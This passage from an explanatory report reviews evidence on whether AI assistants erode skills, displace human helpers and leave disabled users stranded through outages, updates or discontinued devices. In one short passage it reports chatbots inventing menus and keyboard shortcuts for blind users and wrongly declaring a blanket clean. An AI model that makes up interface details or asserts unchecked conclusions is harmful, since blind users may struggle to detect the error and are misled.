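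Other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it, although the difference could be chance. Since the software usually raises detection in randomized trials, this hints that the patients or the pace of work had changed too. Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit by comparing AI with doctors whom AI had already made less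 careful.

If AI did cause the fall, lack of practice probably wasn't the reason. The doctors did at least 648 colonoscopies without AI in about three months, whereas the average physical skill takes 6.5 months of complete disuse to lose half of its gains in accuracy. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when the software was running. Such inattention is still dangerous, but people can presumably correct it faster than they can regain a lost skill.

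A later trial in Norway found no lasting decline in how often doctors detected at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
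|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with less experience | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more experience | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. A moderate loss could have gone unnoticed, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows for a fall to about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did at most 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase.

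Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect may therefore wear off once someone stops using an aid for good. But a person whose glasses suddenly break was relying on them until then, which is closer to the Polish doctors' situation.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years at a Japanese center that had the software in half of its examination rooms. Detection did not decline in the other rooms either, and the doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. Like the Polish doctors, the Japanese doctors kept working without AI part of the time. Overall, there is some evidence that doctors find less on days when the AI is off, but little evidence that they lose the skill.

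### Students who practiced with a chatbot

The evidence on learning is stronger because researchers assigned the AI at random. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute math sessions, a teacher went over a topic, and the students practiced on their own and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

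During practice, some classes had a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT. Others had a guarded tutor, which used the same AI model (GPT-4) but was instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. Teachers had also given it the correct solutions and common mistakes. The remaining classes had only their notes and textbook. The table shows scores out of 100. The figure for the classes without AI is their average score, and the figures for the other two groups are that average plus the estimated effect of the AI.

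| During practice | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower on the exam than those who had never had AI. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no detectable difference to exam scores, so doing well with an aid is very weak evidence of what a person can do without it.

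The researchers concluded that students did worse mainly because they used the chatbot as a "crutch", copying answers without working through the problem. They also checked whether it had taught students wrong methods. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, they asked it each practice problem ten times, using the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" It was right only 51% of the time, but students did not do clearly worse on the exam problems whose practice versions it had most often got wrong. Students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

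This is a small-scale example of non-acquisition. The exam, taken right after the practice, showed that students had learned less from it, but not that they had lost any math they already knew. The researchers did not test whether the students caught up later.

Adults can do worse without an aid even at something they learned long ago. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people recruited online to solve fraction problems, and gave some of them an AI that already had the answers. They then took the AI away without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped more of them. But the researchers had excluded people who solved few of the earlier problems, and AI could have helped weak participants avoid exclusion. They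 fixed this in a second experiment, with 585 people, by adding a test at the start. The share of correct answers was then 71% for people who had used AI and 77% for the others. This smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping no longer was.

People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People who had the AI available but ignored it solved 89%, and those who never had it solved 77%. Having an unused chatbot would hardly make anyone better at fractions, so the people who ignored it were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the groups had scored similarly on the easy first test. This selection effect also weakens the evidence that asking for answers, rather than hints, made people do worse.

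### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 competent programmers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

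The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). Anthropic sells AI coding assistants, so it had no obvious interest in this result. The largest gap was on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them unaided, which probably taught them how. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

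Scores within the AI group varied greatly with how people used the AI. Four programmers who left all the code to the AI averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, close to the group without AI. Two had the AI write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the code, and averaged 86%. These figures suggest that the way people use AI affects their scores, but they don't test this, because the groups are very small and people chose their own approach.

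The quiz followed within minutes, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether such scores predict long-term skill. The assistant was also an older kind that answers questions in a chat window. Anthropic expects agents, which write and run code by themselves, to have a stronger effect on learning.

### Experiments in which AI helped

Other researchers have found that students learn more with AI, including with a general chatbot that has no safeguards. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also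 wrote better essays without help.

Most students who used the AI had it explain things. Only 9% mainly had it do the work for them, and their essays were no better than anyone else's a week later. The undergraduates needed to understand a subject, which an explanation helps with, while the Turkish students had been practicing a procedure and could skip the practice by getting an answer from the chatbot. The undergraduates also spent slightly less of their time writing and slightly more reading and searching.

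*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports a German experiment that tested whether students should work alone before getting AI help. 334 university students spent 25 minutes on an economics text. Some had no AI, some had an AI tutor throughout, and some got the tutor only after ten minutes of reading. The researchers expected the last group to learn most. Instead, students with the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those without AI on an unaided test, while students who got the tutor late did not do significantly better than those without AI. The late group asked many questions as soon as the tutor appeared, which may have interrupted their reading. The difference between the two AI groups was only marginally significant, but it counts against a simple rule that more time without the aid is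 better.

In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginning programmers who had used an AI code generator also did about as well without it as other learners, both immediately and a week later. The course made them practice by having them modify code by hand after writing code with the AI. Contractor and Reyes also describe a 2026 study in which senior patent lawyers drafted better on their own after using an AI assistant, while junior ones did not.

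### Communication aids and speech

People who work with disabled children have argued for decades about whether an aid can suppress a natural ability. Children who speak little or not at all may use manual signs, picture boards or books, or devices that speak a word when the child presses a symbol. Specialists call these augmentative and alternative communication. Many parents fear that a child who can point to a picture of juice will have no reason to say the word.

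The standard review is by Millar, Light and Schlosser (2006), *The Impact of Augmentative and Alternative Communication Intervention on the Speech Production of Individuals With Developmental Disabilities*. They found 23 studies of 67 people, but only 27 of them were in studies sound enough to show how the intervention affected their speech. Twenty-four of those 27 spoke more afterwards, though most of the gains were modest. Three showed no change and none spoke less.

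Later reviews had broadly similar findings. Schlosser and Wendt (2008) found no decline in speech among children with autism who used an aid, and mostly small gains. White and colleagues (2021) also found that people with autism often spoke more, though their use of the aid tended to improve more than their speech. Romski and colleagues (2010) ran a randomized trial in which 62 toddlers who began with fewer than ten spoken words completed one of three programs, two of which included a speech-generating device. They concluded that the device did not hinder speech and could help it.

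These children had very little speech for the aid to replace. They also got extra practice from the lessons that came with the aid, in which an adult communicated with them, and from speaking devices, which pronounce a word each time the child chooses it. Once a child can say a word clearly, saying it is usually quicker than finding the picture, so the child still has a reason to speak.

Many of the studies follow only a handful of children, and researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing cases. The children often still had the aid when researchers counted their spoken words, so these were not strictly unaided tests. Most of the interventions in the 2006 review used signs or pictures, which leave the user to choose every word, so the findings may not apply to AI software that composes whole sentences for someone who could have said them slowly.

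### Powered wheelchairs for young children

Families and therapists have similarly feared that a small child who can drive a powered wheelchair will not bother to crawl or walk. In *Effects of Power Wheelchairs on the Development and Function of Young Children With Severe Motor Impairments*, Jones, McEwen and Neas (2012) randomly assigned 28 children aged 14 to 30 months to have a powered wheelchair or not. After a year, the children with wheelchairs had gained more in understanding language and in mobility, and needed less help from their caregivers.

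This is good evidence that the wheelchair helped, but weaker evidence that it did not harm children's ability to move without it, because a child can score well for mobility by driving. Bottos and colleagues (2001) addressed the question more directly in children aged three to eight with tetraplegia (impairment of all four limbs). After some months with a powered wheelchair, the children were more independent and their motor impairment had not changed significantly, but the study had no comparison group. Neither study provides much evidence about children who can walk short distances but start to drive them instead, for whom the wheelchair could plausibly replace practice.

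### Does replaced practice explain the results?

The table sets the main results against the hypothesis.

| Aid | Effect on practice | Afterwards, without the aid | Fit with the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot (Bastani and colleagues) | Replaced much of it | Worse | Good |
| Guarded tutor (Bastani and colleagues) | Left most of it in place | No clear difference | Good |
| Coding assistant (Shen and Tamkin) | Replaced some of it | Worse | Good |
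| AI for study and essays (Contractor and Reyes) | Replaced some writing, added explanation | Better | Partial |
| AI tutor beside a textbook (Fischer and colleagues) | Added explanation | Better, most of all with constant access | Partial |
| Polyp detection in Poland (Budzyń and colleagues) | Left a large share of it in place | Worse | Poor |
| Polyp detection in Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) | Changed all of it for a time | No clear difference | Poor |
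| Signs, pictures and speaking devices | Added some | Speech the same or better | Good |
| Powered wheelchairs | Opened a new activity | No sign of harm, but hardly tested | Weak |

The Turkish experiment is the best test in the table because the researchers randomly assigned each class a kind of help. But the guarded tutor differed from the plain chatbot both in withholding answers and in having the correct solutions.

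The hypothesis fits the doctors' results least well. Doctors in Poland kept practicing and still found fewer adenomas, while those in Norway had AI for every colonoscopy in the middle phase and showed no clear loss. Polyp software may replace very little practice, because the doctor still steers the camera and examines the bowel. That would explain the Norwegian result, but the Polish decline would need another cause, such as inattention or the change in patients. However, the hypothesis is easy to save if we decide how much practice an aid replaced only after seeing the result. A fair test would measure practice separately, as Contractor and Reyes did when they asked students how they had spent their time.

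Evidence from outside the laboratory is similar, but people chose whether to use AI, so those who did may already have differed from those who didn't. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in their practice records were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for major contests. The best programmers may use AI to practice more while others use it to practice less, or they may improve however they practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, but they may have asked because they found the puzzles hard.

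AI can also supply practice that people would not otherwise get. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), students who had practiced with an AI program scored 67.6% on a business plan, compared with 60.5% for those who had not. The comparison group had only 16 students, and the result barely reached statistical significance.

Two findings from earlier sections also fit the hypothesis. Adults with cochlear implants who went on watching faces kept their lipreading, and people who followed GPS directions tended to know less about the places they had been through. The hypothesis is a reasonable working rule, as long as "practice" means practicing the part of the task that the person will later have to do alone. A blind traveler, for example, doesn't practice orientation just by using a cane on every walk.

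### How far this applies to disabled people

Some of the findings should apply directly to disabled people. A blind student who asks a chatbot for the answers to algebra problems skips the same practice as the students in Turkey, and a deaf programmer learning Trio is in the same position as a hearing one. Newly blind people, and others learning a disability skill for the first time, are more like the programmers learning a new library than the doctors with 27 years of experience. If an AI announces every turn, newly blind people may never make the mistakes that teach people how to recover from a wrong turn.

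The findings apply less well to someone who had no skill to lose, like the veteran with quadriplegia who takes photos with voice-controlled glasses. Shen and Tamkin mention a study of consultants without technical training who could do data science with AI but not once the AI was gone. Its researchers compared the AI to an "exoskeleton".

Motivation also differs, because the people in Liu and colleagues' experiments knew that a wrong answer would have no consequences for them, so giving up was easy. A deaf patient whose captions fail during a medical appointment has a strong reason to keep trying, so the increase in skipped problems may not carry over to such situations. The students' failure to notice that they had learned less probably does carry over to daily use, since a person who uses an assistant every day gets few chances to find out what they can do without it.

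The largest difference is how long people use the AI. Sessions in the learning experiments lasted from about ten minutes to an hour and a half, and the Polish study covered three months, but a disabled person may use an assistant many times a day for years. Small losses could add up over that time, or people could learn to use the tool in ways that keep their skills, as some of the programmers did within half an hour.

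The closest study of disabled users, *Screen Reader Users in the Vibe Coding Era* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), did not measure their skill without AI. Its participants were 16 programmers who use screen readers, 13 of them totally blind. They did a task with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, used it in their own work for two weeks and then described their experiences. They came to prefer its more automated features, and moved from writing code to supervising the AI as it wrote. If relying on an aid weakens skill, this change should weaken their coding. But Copilot also gave them more access to designing the visual parts of programs, which is hard to do with a screen reader. Short tasks without Copilot at the start and end of the study would have shown whether their own coding had changed.

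## Do AI assistants replace human helpers and social ties?

AI doesn't seem to have stopped people from asking others for help with tasks they can't do alone. Blind users of the largest visual assistance app now send far more requests to AI than to volunteers, but the company says volunteer calls have gone up too. Changes in help from family, friends and neighbors are much harder to measure because no company records that help.

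People are a good fallback because they can deal with situations no designer planned for. The journalist who crossed Lagos without a cane needed help from a colleague and two strangers, even though the app was working. In Hadley's *Be My Eyes*, a podcast episode from about mid-2024, the app's chief executive, Mike Buckley, recalls reading street signs to guide a man lost in an Indian town, and spending about 15 minutes looking for a dog's bone in a very big field. A neighbor or passer-by can also help without the user's phone, unlike a volunteer on a video call.

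### How remote help works

In remote sighted assistance, a sighted person helps a blind user by looking through the user's phone or glasses camera. Be My Eyes looks for a volunteer who speaks the user's language and is in a time zone where it is daytime, and it reports an average wait of less than ten seconds. Users can also call people they already trust instead of strangers or paid interpreters like Aira's. Be My Eyes brought this feature, called Groups, to Meta's glasses in April 2026 (Be My Eyes, 2026).

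Before AI descriptions became common, most people used remote sighted assistance sparingly. McDonnall's *Remote Sighted Assistance App Use* reports a 2023 survey of 325 blind and low-vision people who were employed or looking for work. About 64% used such an app at least monthly. Of those users, 54.1% opened it once a week or less and about 20% at least once a day, but 45.4% called it very important or essential to their daily lives. People tend to use a fallback this way, rarely but when a lot depends on it.

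### Volunteer calls and AI requests

The only separate figures for volunteers and AI come from Buckley's interview with Hadley. Be My Eyes was then handling over a million volunteer calls a year, and its AI sessions had grown from one million to more than 1.6 million a month in three or four months. At that rate, AI sessions outnumbered volunteer calls by about 19 to 1. In January 2025, Be My Eyes (2025) reported more than 43 million requests a year, without saying how many went to volunteers. If volunteers were still taking about one million calls a year, they were handling about 2% of requests.

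Most of those AI sessions can't have replaced volunteer calls, because there were probably never that many calls. They may have replaced questions to a spouse or colleague, or they may be questions that people would not previously have asked anyone. Survey results are consistent with people asking AI about much smaller things. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), a report for the American Foundation for the Blind, analyzes a 2025 survey that included 290 blind and low-vision users of AI descriptions. About half used them at least once a day.

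Volunteer calls may even be increasing. In Be My Eyes' *How AI and Humans Are Transforming Accessibility* (2025), Buckley says calls to volunteers have gone up alongside AI sessions. This is a marketing page and gives no numbers. The number of users grew by more than 30% in 2024, so total calls could rise even if the average user called less. For example, if calls had grown by 10% that year, calls per user would have fallen by about 15%.

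When McDonnall asked app users in 2023 whether they preferred help from a human or from AI, 69.2% said it depended on the task, 28.2% preferred a human and 2.6% preferred AI. AI descriptions were new then and have improved since, so preferences may have changed.

### Looking for a stain

*(Computer) Vision in Action* (Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues, 2026) closely compares a volunteer's help with an AI's. The researchers filmed a blind woman in Denmark, whom they call Laura, after she had spilled liquid on her bed and could not tell whether it had stained the blanket. She first tried ChatGPT's voice mode with her phone's camera on. When that failed, she called a Be My Eyes volunteer, whom the researchers call Morgan.

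ChatGPT told Laura that the blanket looked clean and that she was "good to go". She moved the phone, pushed some clothes aside, asked about the new view and held the camera still for the answer. She did this four times. ChatGPT never suggested a better angle or asked what she could feel, so Laura had to decide where to look next, though she couldn't see what the camera had missed.

Morgan could not see a stain at first either. When Laura's hand came into view, Morgan told her to feel around, then interrupted herself to ask Laura to wait and back up. She asked Laura to touch the camera and then put her hand on the bed directly beneath it. This showed Laura where the camera was pointing and let Morgan give directions relative to Laura's hand. Morgan told her to move it to the right, said "right there" as it reached the spot, and confirmed the spot when Laura scratched at it.

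The two attempts took about the same time. Rudaz and colleagues note that ChatGPT did not agree with Laura on a reference point that she could touch and that was visible on camera, tell her how to move the camera, use what she could feel, or change what it was saying as the picture changed. They attribute much of this to voice agents being designed to speak after the user has finished talking, rather than when something appears on camera. That would also explain why ChatGPT's live video failed to announce the umbrella that one of Chang and colleagues' participants kept asking about.

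The comparison covers one woman, one stain and one version of ChatGPT, so it can't show how often volunteers do better. Laura had also cleared some of the bed before Morgan saw it. A newer agent that speaks up unprompted might do much of what Morgan did, but Rudaz and colleagues are not sure that an agent should speak up unprompted. They ask whether it should perhaps stay silent except about dangers such as an approaching car, because an agent that comments without being asked chooses what deserves attention in someone's home, and a blind user has few ways to check that choice.

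### Forums and chatbots

Blind people also help each other, especially with computers. Official instructions often assume the reader can see a screenshot and use a mouse. Members of forums such as AppleVis use screen readers themselves, so they can say which keys to press. Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, interviewed 14 blind people who used both forums and AI chatbots for this kind of problem.

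Participants said forums were the first place they looked for help, and they valued answers from people who had faced the same fault. But listening to a 20-post thread could take 25 to 30 minutes because the screen reader announced every username, date and repeated quotation. Ten participants said the solution was often scattered over several posts. A correction that applied only to one version of the software could be buried in the middle of a reply.

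Chatbots answered directly, but often with instructions a blind person could not use. One told a participant who had said she was blind to look at a screenshot. Others invented menus and keyboard shortcuts. A blind person may have to go through the whole window with a screen reader before concluding that the AI made up a button, which a sighted person could see at once was missing. One participant who asked about a Windows screen reader got iPhone steps mixed in, apparently from an earlier chat.

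All 14 participants used AI every day, while only five used forums daily and four visited them about once every two weeks. So even people who say they go to forums first use AI more often, although they may be using it for other purposes. Kodandaram and colleagues recruited only people who used both, which leaves out anyone who had already given up forums for AI. They also collected opinions and examples but did not test whether AI or forums solved more problems.

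### Reasons to ask a machine

The simplest reason to ask AI is that it's always available. This is a small advantage over a volunteer who answers within ten seconds, but a large one over a daughter who is at work or a forum reply that arrives the next day. Users can also ask the same thing repeatedly. One person in McDonnall's survey liked being able to ask Be My AI anything "without it getting tired of answering or thinking my question is arbitrary".

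AI can also spare people embarrassment. A woman told Buckley that sometimes she didn't want a volunteer in her kitchen, which might be messy. Kodandaram and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than 60% of blind and low-vision participants preferred asking accessibility forums to asking sighted colleagues, often because they did not want to seem less capable. Asking a chatbot also avoids this worry. A chatbot can read a letter without an acquaintance seeing it, although many people would still choose a human reader over an AI that shared the image with a technology company.

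AI assistants may also ease the burden on family. Hans Jørgen Wiberg, who was losing his sight, started Be My Eyes partly because he was frustrated at always having to call family and friends. Relatives who no longer have to read every label may have more time to enjoy the person's company. Ricky Enger, who hosts the Hadley podcast, describes how a friend sends photos of her cat. They have the AI describe each one and then talk about what it got right and wrong.

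### What users could lose

If small requests for help keep some people in touch with others, an assistant that handles those requests could leave them with fewer people to call in an emergency. This effect is plausible, particularly for people who live alone, but it is a guess. A neighbor who comes in to read the mail may stay for coffee and notice that the heating is off. However, the same person might use the assistant to get out more and meet new people.

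A shortage of volunteers looks unlikely for now. *Years ago, I signed up to be a blind stranger's eyes*, written by a Be My Eyes volunteer and published by sheets.works, reports about 18 volunteers per user in 2020 and still ten in July 2026. The volunteer answered two calls in the early months and has had none since. On Buckley's 2024 figures, if a million calls a year were shared evenly among 7.4 million volunteers, each would get one call about every seven years. The pool could shrink a great deal before anyone had to wait. A bigger problem may be that volunteers get almost no practice at the techniques Morgan used so well.

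Paid helpers are more likely to be replaced, because someone has to keep paying them. Double Tap's *AI with a Human Touch* reports that Aira is training an AI on recordings of calls from customers who agree to it. The AI is meant for small jobs such as reading mail. Interpreters will still handle complex ones, and Aira says it doesn't expect to remove them. Replacement is further along in captioning, and users often have no say in it. A deaf person at a lecture, for example, gets whatever captions the organizer has chosen. Hanuschock and Silverman write that automation is increasingly replacing human captioners, yet 67% of the disabled caption users in the survey thought human captions were better.

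Chatbots could also weaken forums, because a forum answer stays public for the next person, while a chatbot's answer usually stays in a private chat. If enough people stopped posting, there would be fewer solutions from blind users for others to find and for future AI models to learn from. There is no clear sign of this at AppleVis, where visitors rose by 14% in the three months after Be My Eyes bought the site in August 2024. But the purchase itself may have attracted the extra visitors, and visitor numbers don't measure how many people answer questions.

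Asking for help also takes practice. A blind person learns how to stop a stranger, say exactly what is needed and refuse the wrong kind of help. Someone who nearly always asks an AI gets less of this practice, and might find asking people hardest when the AI fails. No study described here has tested that. AI also doesn't always remove the need to ask. Among deaf and hard-of-hearing people who used AI captions daily, 47% had to request them or set them up at least half the time, although that group was only about 29 people.

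### Interdependence

Many disability researchers reject the idea that a person should need as little help as possible, an assumption behind much of the worry about AI and human help. They use the term interdependence to mean that everyone relies on others and that disabled people build access from many sources at once. *Cripping AI* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes these sources as a network of people, objects and cues in the environment. A blind traveler may combine a cane, the feel of the ground and the movements of a sighted guide, without treating reliance on any of them as a failure of independence.

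On this view, disability depends partly on what other people can do. Tang and colleagues give the example of Martha's Vineyard, an American island where sign language was once so common that people who could not sign appeared disabled. Disabled people also help others. Someone who gets an answer on a forum may later answer a newcomer's question, but loses that role if everyone asks a chatbot instead.

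Interdependence is a way of judging outcomes, and it doesn't predict how AI will affect them. An AI assistant can be a useful part of someone's network. Tang and colleagues still want human help to be available when AI reaches its limits, partly because people need that help to trust the service. But relatives can be impatient, and strangers can grab an arm without asking. A person with an AI, two willing neighbors and a volunteer app is better placed than someone with only one of these, regardless of how much either person does alone.

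### Chatbots and loneliness

In the best-known trial of chatbots and loneliness, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The clearest pattern was that people who chose to use the chatbot more tended to be lonelier, socialize less with other people and depend more on the chatbot emotionally.

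This doesn't show that heavy use made them lonely. Participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so the link could be a selection effect. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether they would have been better off without one. To find out, researchers would have to assign some people to use it a lot and others little or not at all.

The result is also hard to apply to disabled people. A blind person may ask an assistant dozens of questions a day, such as which can holds the soup, without any emotional attachment. This is very different from confiding in a chatbot, and the heavy use may only mean that many things lack labels the person can read. But someone who starts using a general-purpose assistant to read labels could go on to use it for company.

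To study the effect on disabled people's networks, researchers would need to ask them whom they could call on to read a letter, give them a lift or come over in an emergency, then ask again a year or two after some of them had started using an assistant. A comparison group would be important because networks also shrink with age, and losing sight or hearing can itself cut people off from friends. It is unclear whether anyone has done such a study. The surveys by McDonnall and the American Foundation for the Blind asked about tools but not about how many people respondents could still turn to.

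## What happens when an assistant fails, changes or is withdrawn?

Outages usually come without warning and end within a day. When a maker ends support for a device, users may get more than a year's notice, but the loss is permanent. Companies and monitoring sites record how long a service was down, but there is almost no public record of what disabled users did during that time. The harm depends largely on whether their fallback still worked, and recent outages have disrupted both AI assistants and access to human helpers on the same day.

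The table gives one documented case of each main kind of failure.

| Failure | Case | People affected | Notice | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud outage | Be My Eyes calls, October 20, 2025 | Blind users calling for help | None | Ordinary phone calls, people nearby |
| Flat battery | Camera glasses that seemed to be charging, July 2026 | Their blind owner | None | The owner's phone |
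| Changed behavior | Be My AI and faces, 2023 | Blind people testing the feature | Apparently none | Descriptions of other things |
| End of support | Kanso 1 sound processor, September 30, 2025 | Wearers in the United States and Canada | About 20 months | Processors that had not broken |
| Company collapse | Argus II retinal implant, March 2020 | Up to about 350 recipients | None | Implants that had not broken |
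| Government order | Two Anthropic models, June 12 to July 1, 2026 | All their users | None | Anthropic's other models |

### Outages and lost connections

On October 20, 2025, blind people had trouble reaching human helpers through Be My Eyes for a total of about nine hours. From 06:55 to 11:49 UTC, users could not connect calls because of a fault at the company's cloud provider (Be My Eyes' *Incident*, 2025). The trouble returned from 16:11 to 20:23, though some calls got through in the later hours (Be My Eyes, 2025). The company's 2024 figure of a million volunteer calls a year averages about 114 an hour, so perhaps as many as 1,000 calls failed that day. The incident notices cover only calls, so it is unclear whether the AI descriptions kept working.

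The fault was in a group of Amazon data centers in Virginia. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* that it began in the records that other programs use to find one of Amazon's databases. Amazon runs three copies of the program that updates these records so that updates can continue if one fails, but the outage happened because two copies working at the same time interfered with each other. One was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. The other, which was clearing out old sets, then deleted that set and left no addresses. Engineers had to repair the records by hand, and resulting faults in other services brought the disruption to about 14.5 hours.

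Other ways of reaching a person failed too. People who phoned call centers that used an Amazon phone system heard busy tones or silence, and heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging app Signal was down for hours. A blind person who turned from Be My Eyes to a company's helpline or to a friend on Signal could have run into the same fault.

Be My Eyes had a much shorter problem on June 1, 2026, when a slow database delayed or blocked calls for 37 minutes, with delays of up to a minute (Be My Eyes, 2026). ChatGPT also had several outages in 2026, most of them partial. The tracking site IsAIDownNow recorded errors lasting four hours and 24 minutes on November 25 (*ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026*) and 52 minutes on November 30 (*ChatGPT problems on 30 November 2026*).

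A partial outage can be a complete one for some users. For about 15 hours in May 2026, ChatGPT often failed to transcribe speech. IsDown's *Elevated transcription failures affecting ChatGPT & Codex* (2026) classes the incident as minor. People who could type had an easy alternative, but someone with a spinal cord injury who controls a phone by voice might not have had one.

An assistant can also keep working but lose access to the user's information. Microsoft's email and chat services failed in November 2026. The outage lasted more than 24 hours, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), and affected 74 countries, according to *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese newspaper 证券时报 reports in *微软突发，大面积宕机* (2026) that it also hit the connectors that OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants use to reach Microsoft accounts. Presumably,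 a blind office worker could still have asked ChatGPT a question but could not have had it read the morning's email aloud.

Sometimes the service is running but the user cannot reach it. Haranas also lists a nationwide Verizon outage in 2026 that hit millions of wireless customers in the United States. Customers at home could have used Wi-Fi from another provider. On the street, losing the signal would have cut users off from the AI, the volunteers and their families at once, as an empty phone battery does.

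### An update that changes the assistant

An update can remove one ability and leave the rest working. In 2023, Be My AI stopped describing people's faces. According to Redmond, users who had thought of the tool as life-changing were extremely upset, argued about it in Facebook groups and blamed Be My Eyes. The company then said in a statement that the model belonged to OpenAI, whose system might blur faces or leave them out during testing.

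Users who had relied on Be My Eyes to describe family photographs had to go back to asking people. Be My Eyes could not restore the old version on its own, because another company controlled the model. Makers of AI apps often rent the model their app depends on, and they may have no more say over changes to it than their users do.

### The end of support

When a manufacturer ends support for a device, the device keeps working, but the user can no longer get it repaired. The implant maker Cochlear gave unusually long notice before ending support for the Kanso 1, one of its sound processors. Cochlear (2024) told clinics in January 2024 that it would stop repairing the Kanso 1 and stop selling parts for it in the United States and Canada after September 30, 2025. It promised to honor any warranty that ran beyond that date.

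Cochlear ended support for another processor, the Nucleus 7, in the United States on January 31, 2026, with several exceptions. It will still repair processors under warranty, and some insurance plans also extend support. For people on Medicare or Medicaid, the public health insurance programs, it continues repairs until the processor is both out of warranty and five years old. People with an old type of implant, the CI22M, can still get repairs, parts and replacements, because no newer processor works with it.

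Everyone else will eventually need a newer processor. Most commercial insurers require a clinic visit within the previous two years and look for evidence that the old processor is failing or no longer meets the wearer's needs. Someone whose Nucleus 7 works perfectly may therefore be unable to replace it in advance. If it then breaks, that person will hear nothing through the implant until the new one arrives. However, Cochlear tells clinics that insurers typically accept the end of support for the Kanso 1 as a sufficient reason to replace it.

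Notice is of little use to people who cannot afford a replacement. *Cochlear Implant Users Face Grim Future Without Repair or Upgrades* (Pam, 2023) quotes an article from the repair company iFixit about Vikas, a boy in India who was born deaf and received an implant at age four through a government program for poor families. Four years later, the manufacturer told his parents that it would no longer service his basic model and that they would have to buy a "compulsory upgrade".

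### When the maker collapses

Second Sight, a company in California, made the Argus II, an implant that gave blind people a very crude form of vision. *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) explains that a camera on a pair of glasses sent video to a processing unit, which reduced it to a pattern of 60 pixels. The glasses transmitted this pattern to electrodes on the retina. Terry Byland, who had the implant, could see the white stripes of a crosswalk and keep within them.

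In July 2019, Second Sight told users in writing that it would stop making the implant but that its support would not change. In March 2020 it ran out of money and laid off more than 80 of its 108 employees, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*. It did not tell users. Ross Doerr had received his implant the year before and was expecting a software upgrade. He heard about the layoffs when he called his rehabilitation therapist, who had just lost her job. He says he learned that lifetime support lasts only as long as the company that promises it.

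More than 350 people had received the implant, but fewer were still using it in 2020 because some implants had failed or been removed. The rest worked until something broke. Second Sight had a limited stock of spare glasses and processing units, but most users apparently did not know this until reporters began asking questions. One man whose processing unit shattered in November 2020 had to find a refurbished one by asking around. Nobody could repair the part inside the eye, so a user whose implant failed had to leave it there or have surgery to remove it.

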